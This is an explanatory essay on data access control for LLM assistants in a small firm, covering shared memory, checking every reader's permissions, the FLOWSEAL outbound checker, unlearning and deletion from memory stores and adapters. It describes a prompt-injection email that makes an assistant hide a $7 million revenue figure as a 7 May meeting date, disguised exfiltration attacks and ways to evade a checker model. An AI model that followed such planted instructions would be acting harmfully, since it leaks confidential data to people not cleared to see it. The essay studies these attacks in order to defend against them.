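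In one of their tests, five users with the same permissions asked partly overlapping questions. Sharing memory reduced database calls by up to 61 per cent compared with keeping separate memories, and accuracy was slightly better. In another, the researchers gradually granted and then withdrew permissions, and users reached only the agents and resources they were allowed at the time. Neither test measured whether the text of a shared entry revealed something its reader shouldn't know.

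Wang, Unal and colleagues did test the text. Their system, MIXUA, splits each session's record into a protected part and a reusable part, and gives them to separate writers. Anything written from the protected part can go only into that user's own memory. The label therefore depends on which part the writer was given, not on whether the writer classifies the text as sensitive, although the initial split still has to be right.

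The researchers planted private facts in users' files, and at most 0.02 per cent of probes found one in memory that another user could read. The agents had opened a planted file in only 11 to 26 per cent of attempts, so many probes had nothing to find. Users' preferences, such as date formats, leaked more often, in 0.9 to 4.8 per cent of probes. The main versions of MIXUA passed 86 to 90 per cent of tasks in the third round. Some of that advantage may come from giving agents more remembered text, but a version that supplied less text than the private memories still passed 85.3 per cent of tasks.

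*GateMem* (2026) reports less encouraging results. It tested a range of shared-memory systems on 91 long scenarios and found a consistent tension among usefulness, access control and deletion. One way to reduce the risk is to share less. The system in *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) lets colleagues share task settings and finished work, but never stores transcripts or the model's reasoning. This would keep a stray remark by Asha out of the shared workspace unless the finished work included it.

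### Ben's reply to Carla

All these designs control what a person can retrieve, but the person who asks for a text isn't always its only reader. Suppose Carla emails Ben about a joint project, and he asks the assistant to draft a reply. The assistant checks that Ben may read a Finance budget, retrieves it, and uses it in the draft. Ben sends the reply, and Carla, who has no access to Finance documents, learns what the budget contains.

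Checking only Carla's permissions would fail in the other direction, because Ben sees the draft before she does.

| Permissions checked | Documents the assistant may use | Possible leak |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's only | 100 public, 40 Finance | Finance information reaches Carla |
| Carla's only | 100 public, 20 HR | HR information reaches Ben |
| Both | 100 public | None through these documents |

Bhatt and colleagues therefore require software to check everyone involved before any retrieved content reaches the model. If P is the set of people who will see the output, including the person who asked for it, the assistant may use only

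usable(P) = ⋂ readable(p), taken over every person p in P

Copying in Asha wouldn't change the result for Ben and Carla, since she may read everything. If several people write a document together, the check has to cover everyone who can read it. The firm should apply the same rule to memory entries. Otherwise, a note the assistant saved about the budget last month could reach Carla even though the budget could not.

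Having Ben read the draft is a poor substitute for this check. Bhatt and colleagues describe an attack in which an incoming email hides an instruction to look up a project's revenue and suggest a meeting on the matching date. The assistant finds that revenue is $7 million and proposes 7 May. The user sees an ordinary suggestion and approves it, and a filter that scans outgoing messages for confidential figures finds nothing. If the software checks the sender's permissions first, the revenue figure never reaches the model, so the draft can't encode it.

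When a useful reply needs restricted content, Bhatt and colleagues would have the software ask for the user's explicit consent, or leave the content out if the assistant sends messages without review. Consenting declassifies the content, and Ben may not have the authority to do that, since permission to read a Finance budget doesn't include permission to release it. The request should also name the source document, because nobody could judge the risk from "7 May" alone.

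### Checking messages outside the model

The rule works when the software knows the readers before it retrieves anything. A personal assistant may read a document for one purpose and only later write to someone else. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, address this with FLOWSEAL, which checks messages as they leave. Code outside the model intercepts every attempt to write or share something and follows these steps:

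1. If the owner of the data has marked the recipient as trusted, send the message.
2. If the owner has marked the recipient as untrusted, block it.
3. If the recipient is unknown, list the protected records that the assistant may have used and that this recipient isn't authorised to receive. If there are none, send the message.
4. Otherwise, give those records and the proposed message to a second model, which must answer either SAFE or BLOCKED. Send the message only if the answer is SAFE.

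If a message is blocked, the assistant can rewrite it or ask the owner for permission to share particular records. The software initially assumes that the assistant may have used every protected record, so messages to unknown recipients will usually go to the second model.

Shim and colleagues compared FLOWSEAL with a detailed prompt that told the assistant to verify identities and obtain consent before sharing anything. They tested both against three attacks that disguise a request for information as ordinary work, running each of 105 scenarios three times. The table gives the percentage of sensitive items that leaked.

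| Attack | Detailed prompt | FLOWSEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the assistant to fill in its part of a shared page | 52.2 | 0.5 |
| Ask it to delete the false entries from a list of true and false facts | 75.6 | 2.3 |
| Ask by email for a one-word reply, while a shared page asks for the details | 43.8 | 2.2 |

The prompt failed because the model followed the consent procedure only when it recognised a request for private information. In the second attack, the assistant discloses secrets without writing them, because the entries it leaves in place are the true ones. FLOWSEAL's code runs regardless of how the model interprets the task.

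With FLOWSEAL, the assistant completed 72.4 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 44.7 per cent with the detailed prompt and 75.9 per cent with the best of the other defences. But none of those tasks required protected information. In a separate test, the owner would have agreed to share the records if asked. With FLOWSEAL, the assistant disclosed only 32.7 per cent of the items it should have, compared with between 61.0 and 85.6 per cent with the other defences. It also asked for permission less often with FLOWSEAL than with the others.

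FLOWSEAL protects one person's records from outsiders, so the firm would need to adapt it by keeping a separate list of trusted recipients for each label. A single list that marked Carla as trusted would let her receive Finance information as well as HR information.

### When a model decides what is safe

Shim and colleagues prove that nothing derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient unless the second model wrongly answers SAFE. The code guarantees that the second model checks the message, but not that its answer is correct.

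When the researchers replaced the second model with a rule that always answered BLOCKED, the assistant completed none of the harmless tasks, so every harmless task that the full system completed relied on the second model's judgement. When the rule always answered SAFE, 24.9 per cent of sensitive items leaked under the first attack. Even when the answer was always BLOCKED, 1.3 per cent of items leaked. Either some information bypassed the check or the model that scored the results made mistakes, so the difference between 0.5 per cent and zero may not mean much.

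The second model's task is easier than the assistant's. It compares a message with a list of records, and the attacker can't argue with it over a long conversation. But the attacker can still influence the message it checks. Shim and colleagues found that paraphrases were its main weakness, and they suggest that an attacker could split one fact across several messages that each look harmless. The second model might also approve a proposal to meet on 7 May, because the same words could appear in a harmless message.

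Low leakage rates are also less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 2.3 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since the checker may always catch one wording and always miss another, but an attacker can look for the wording it misses. Bhattarai and Vu reject probabilistic defences for this reason, pointing out that a single success can be enough to steal a password.

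The decision to block a message can reveal information too. Suppose Carla, who isn't cleared for a Finance file about office closures, asks Ben's assistant to send her four messages, each naming a different office as the one that will close. If the checker blocks only the true one, she can tell which office it is. FLOWSEAL's checker has instructions to block denials as well as confirmations, which should stop all four messages, but this again depends on the model applying those instructions consistently.

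When the firm knows who will read a message, it doesn't have to rely on such a verdict. The assistant can write the message again using only material that every reader may see, as in Siddiqui and colleagues' method, and the software can always send that version. A poor choice by the model would then make the reply to Carla less useful, but it couldn't disclose the Finance budget.

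## Changing or withdrawing a label afterwards

The assistant can safely rewrite Ben's reply only because the software has a current record of what Carla may read, and permissions can change. Suppose Ben moves from Finance to Sales. His memory store holds a summary of a Finance budget, and he has been using a model trained on Finance documents. The move changes neither file, but he is no longer allowed to use them. If the software still lists him as a permitted reader, labels that were correct when it wrote them will give him access he should no longer have.

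How much the firm has to fix depends on what the labels contain. If the summary carries {Finance} and the software looks up Ben's department at every request, one change to the staff directory is enough. In Tiwari and colleagues' design, for instance, the access policy arrives with each question. If the software instead copied the reader list "Asha, Ben" onto the summary, the firm has to find and correct every copy.

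Other changes affect the data's own label. HR might reclassify a public project plan, and then everything derived from it needs a new join. A customer might ask the firm to erase a message, in which case even Asha must lose access to it. Or the firm might discover that the supplier's brochure was fraudulent. The secrecy labels would still be right, but the integrity labels on everything derived from the brochure would be wrong.

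A model is especially exposed to reclassification because one label covers all its training documents. The model for Asha and Ben was trained on 140 documents. If each document has an independent 1 per cent chance per month of being reclassified so that Ben loses access to it, the chance of this happening to at least one document in a given month is 1 − 0.99¹⁴⁰, or about 76 per cent. The firm would then have to withdraw the model from Ben or retrain it.

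### Taking a document out of the weights

Machine unlearning is the general name for removing the influence of training data from a model. The firm has four main options:

| Method | What the firm does | Main cost | Influence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Starts again from the public base model without the document | A full training run | None |
| Shards | Retrains only the part that used the document | Many models to store and run | None, if the parts are isolated |
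| Deleting an adapter | Deletes one file | Loses the whole domain | None, if nothing else used the domain |
| Approximate unlearning | Trains the finished model against the document | A short training run | Unknown |

Saved checkpoints can shorten retraining. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that training can restart from a checkpoint that the removed data never affected. If the model first saw the document 90 per cent of the way through training, only the last tenth has to be repeated.

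The best-known sharding method is SISA, which Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2021:

1. Split the documents into shards.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, saving checkpoints along the way.
3. Answer each question by combining the outputs of all the models.
4. To delete a document, retrain only the model whose shard contained it.

Smaller shards are quicker to retrain, but each model learns from less data. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) measured this with small models that classify film reviews. Going from 5 shards to 200 cut the time to retrain one shard from 0.19 to 0.0035 seconds and lowered accuracy from 80.7 to 78.6 per cent. For language models, *DP2Unlearning* (2025) describes SISA as impractical because of the computation and memory needed to train, store and run so many models.

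Sharding also saves less retraining as deletion requests accumulate. With 20 equal shards, ten random deletions affect about 40 per cent of the shards, and 50 affect about 92 per cent. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) found that SISA took about as long as full retraining when every shard needed an update. *IDSISA* (2026) lets shards learn from one another to improve accuracy, but exact deletion then requires retraining all the shards that the record could have reached.

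Separate adapters are in effect shards divided by label. When Ben leaves Finance, the software stops loading the Finance adapter for him, starting with his next question. Deleting one Finance document takes more work because the firm has to retrain the adapter on the other 39. It must also rebuild anything else that used the document, such as Asha's joint Finance and HR adapter or a selector fitted to Finance samples.

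Approximate unlearning leaves the old weights in place and adjusts them. The simplest version, gradient ascent, reverses the sign of the training update so that the unwanted text x becomes less probable:

θ_new = θ_old + η ∇L(θ_old; x)

Developers usually add ordinary training on other text to limit the damage. They can't just erase the weights that hold a fact, because there is normally no ground truth about which weights those are (*LACUNA*, 2026). The new weights keep the old ones' labels, so giving Ben a Finance model after unlearning is a declassification, and its safety depends on how well the unlearning worked.

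### Forgotten text that comes back

Researchers test unlearning by briefly fine-tuning the model afterwards and checking whether the missing knowledge returns. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied six unlearning methods to the language model Yi-6B. Its accuracy on the removed text fell from 78.9 per cent to as low as 58.2 per cent. One pass of fine-tuning on that text brought accuracy back to about 77 per cent for two of the methods.

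That result alone doesn't prove that the information had stayed in the weights, since the fine-tuning could have taught it again. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. They made a Llama-2 model forget ten of the invented authors in the TOFU questions, then fine-tuned it on questions asking for the full names of other authors. The forgotten names came back, although the new data contained none of them and nobody could have guessed them.

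Other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born, had much less effect, even though they included the names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, these questions restored nothing, while name questions about other authors restored the names within a few updates. According to the researchers, unlearning had mainly suppressed the stock phrasing of the answers ("The full name of the author is…") and had affected the names less, so restoring the phrasing let the model recover the names. In another test, on Harry Potter trivia, even meaningless filler text restored about as much as passages about the books.

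If a firm uses templates for its documents, removes one client's invoices from a model and later fine-tunes the model on other clients' invoices, the shared layout could bring back the deleted details. Yoon and colleagues partly fixed this problem by rewording each question in many ways before making the model unlearn it. The names then stayed hidden through the same relearning test, and the model kept more of its other knowledge.

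Some unlearning methods resist relearning because they damage the model's general abilities. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacked 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Two that still worked well regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten subjects, while versions that regained little had often lost their general abilities too. Two other papers from the second half of 2026, *BLADE* and *Where, What, and How to Forget*, report that relearning also weakens the effect of their own new methods, though the second paper's method slows relearning.

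The best evidence on the other side comes from *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), which made a model unlearn facts on five topics, then trained it for 1,000 steps on two of them. The model answered only 9 of 60 questions on the other three. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) fine-tuned its models on a tenth of the removed data, and its best version stayed close to a model never trained on any of that data. This comparison accounts for whatever a model learns from the fine-tuning itself. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trains a fresh model to imitate the unlearned one. The copy relearns much more slowly, but the developer has to pay for training a new model.

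Unlearning can therefore resist particular attacks, but none of these results bounds what a different attack would recover. Tests based on loss can't confirm that a secret is gone either, since Che and colleagues showed that a model can pass them and still reveal it. The firm should keep the old label on the model until it has retrained.

Even retraining leaves a gap if someone has kept the old version. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, combined the two models' predictions for each next token:

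log q = log p_after + w (log p_before − log p_after)

The removed text is more probable under the old model than under the new one, and a w above 1 exaggerates that difference. Given the first half of each removed passage, the retrained Llama-2 model completed 1.3 per cent of them exactly, the old model 38.4 per cent, and the combination 43.8 per cent. With the smaller Phi-1.5, the combination raised the rate from 10.1 to 22.4 per cent. Most of the risk for Llama-2 comes from the old model, so the firm should delete old versions and any logs of their output probabilities.

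### One deleted message in a memory store

Suppose Asha tells the assistant the alarm code for the Leeds office and later asks it to forget her message. By then the assistant has written a summary that includes the code, as well as a separate note about the alarm, and each has an embedding. When the database deletes the message, it frees the space without overwriting it, and last night's backup contains all of this data.

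In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) counted how many secrets survive in such places. They planted 35 secrets in long conversations, had a small language model write memories from the conversations, and then deleted the messages. Their attacker had every file and all the current encryption keys.

| Where the attacker found the secret | Ordinary deletion | A separate key for each entry | Linera |
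|---|---|---|---|
| Exact words in readable entries | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Exact words in raw files | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Identified from embeddings | 26 | 8 | 0 |
| Its subject mentioned in a derived entry | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| Any of these | 35 | 22 | 0 |

Encrypting each entry and destroying the key for the deleted message cleans up the raw files, but the model's own notes have separate keys, so secrets copied into them survive. When a larger model wrote the memories, 67 of 71 secrets survived this way. Besides their own system, Linera, the researchers tested Mem0, deleting every memory that a search found on the forgotten topics. All three secrets were still on disk, partly because Mem0's history database keeps the text of deleted memories by design.

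In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a weaker attacker, who could only question the assistant. When they deleted the original text but left its summary, the attacker recovered the secret in about 20 per cent of cases, the same as with no deletion. Rewriting, deleting or redacting the summary reduced this to zero. The test covered only 50 conversations, and it would have missed a paraphrase because it looked for an exact random code.

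Embeddings can survive deletion because many databases only mark them as deleted. In *Ghost Vectors* (2026), Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues deleted 500 of 5,000 records from ChromaDB, a popular database for embeddings, and read all 500 deleted embeddings from its files. In a separate test on 98 biographies, a program that turns embeddings back into text recovered 25.5 per cent of people's names. But it did very badly on real intensive-care notes, so the risk depends on the kind of text. The attack worked just as well on a backup copy.

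### What lineage can find

The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that forgetting usually changes one representation of a record while its derived copies survive. Without lineage, software has to search for those copies by their content. A system tested in *HEAMS* (2026) tells a model to select every entry that states or repeats the forgotten fact and leave out entries that only share its topic. This would catch "the Leeds alarm code is 4471" but probably not "Asha's code is her old extension number backwards".

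With lineage, the software can follow recorded links from the message to everything written from it, but it still has to decide what to do with an entry that has several sources. *Stashbird* (2026) keeps a fact if another conversation still supports it, and withdraws affected summaries from search until a model has rewritten them. This preserves more, but a supported fact can keep wording from the deleted conversation.

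Linera is stricter, treating everything the model could see when it wrote an entry as a source of that entry. The encryption key for each derived entry depends on the keys of all its sources. To forget Asha's message, the software changes its master key so that nobody can compute the message's key again. Every descendant of the message then becomes unreadable, including copies in backups that the firm can't edit. This works only if no backup contains the old master key.

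The strict rule removes many harmless entries. If users delete a random share p of their messages, an entry written from f messages survives with probability about (1 − p)^f. At p = 1 per cent, that is 96 per cent for an entry based on four messages but 37 per cent for one based on 100. In the larger test, when the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, forgetting 1 per cent of messages erased 73.0 per cent of its memories. When it took notes on four messages at a time, the loss was 3.8 per cent, and the model answered questions better. Rewriting the lost session summaries from the surviving messages took 19 minutes and restored answer quality.

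Linera suits erasure requests but not Ben's move to Sales, because destroying a key would also take away Asha's access to the entry.

### Logs that are meant to be permanent

Security teams often want a log that nobody can alter. MemLineage keeps an append-only log of entry hashes (short fingerprints computed from each entry) and marks deletions with tombstones. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Kumiho, a system that keeps every past revision for auditing and leaves outdated ones out of normal searches. Keeping old revisions is useful for finding out which payments a fraudulent brochure affected, but it can't satisfy a request for erasure.

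The firm can reconcile the two by logging identifiers, links and encrypted text, and destroying the key when it has to erase something. If it also logs bare hashes, anyone can work out a salary band from its hash by hashing every possible band. The firm can prevent this by adding a random value to each entry before hashing it, and deleting that value with the entry. The links have to stay so that the software can trace later notes back to the deleted one, but they still reveal that an entry existed and how many others came from it.

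### Memories trained into weights

An assistant could also periodically train its stored memories into its weights to avoid having to retrieve them. Microsoft's Frontier Tuning already learns from transcripts of employees' work. Suppose that every weekend the firm trains a personal adapter for each employee on that person's memory entries. Destroying an entry's key would not change an adapter already trained on that entry. Ameur and colleagues leave the connection between erasure from memory and erasure from weights as an open problem.

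The firm would at least need to record which entries went into each version of an adapter and label that version with the join of their labels. It should also train from the public base model every weekend, so that deleted entries are absent from the next adapter. If each version continued from the last, removing a week-three entry after week ten would mean going back to the week-two version and redoing eight weekly runs.

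Linera's proof assumes that the weights don't depend on the forgotten message, but once an adapter has been trained on an entry, anything it writes may reflect that entry, even when the entry is not in the context window. To be safe, the software would have to list the adapter as a source in the lineage of every new note, and one deletion could then erase everything written since the weekend. The firm could avoid this by having the public base model write the notes, but only if it also keeps the adapter's replies out of the text that the base model summarises.

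Personal adapters also mix domains. If Ben's adapter has learned from Finance entries, it carries {Finance}, and he can't use it after he moves. Keeping separate adapters for his public and Finance entries would solve this. That means more adapters, but a firm with three employees could manage them.

### When Ben leaves Finance

In March, the assistant reads a Finance note for Ben and saves a summary in his memory: "Ending the Leeds lease early would cost £90,000". That weekend, the firm uses the summary to train Ben's personal adapter. In May, he moves to Sales.

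| Item | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Staff directory | Relabel: remove Ben from Finance, before anything else |
| Reader lists copied onto entries, indexes or models | Relabel: replace the names with {Finance} |
| Notes that Ben's adapter has helped to write since March | Relabel as {Finance}, then rewrite from sources he may still read |
| The summary and its embedding | Remove from Ben's store; move to the Finance store if Asha needs them |
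| Open sessions and cached answers | Remove any that contain Finance text |
| The model trained on public and Finance documents | Remove Ben's access |
| Ben's personal adapter, with its old versions | Remove, then rebuild from the entries he may still read |
| Ben's search index | Rebuild without the Finance entries |

The original note, the Finance adapter and Asha's access stay as they are. If the firm later restores a backup from April, the software must check it against the current directory, or Ben will get his old permissions back. The firm can't take back anything Ben has already downloaded or remembers.

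If the landlord had a right to have the note erased, the firm would have more to do. It would have to delete the note and the summary from every store, retrain the Finance adapter and any joint adapter that had used them, and destroy the earlier versions of each adapter. Asha would also lose the £90,000 figure unless another document contained it.
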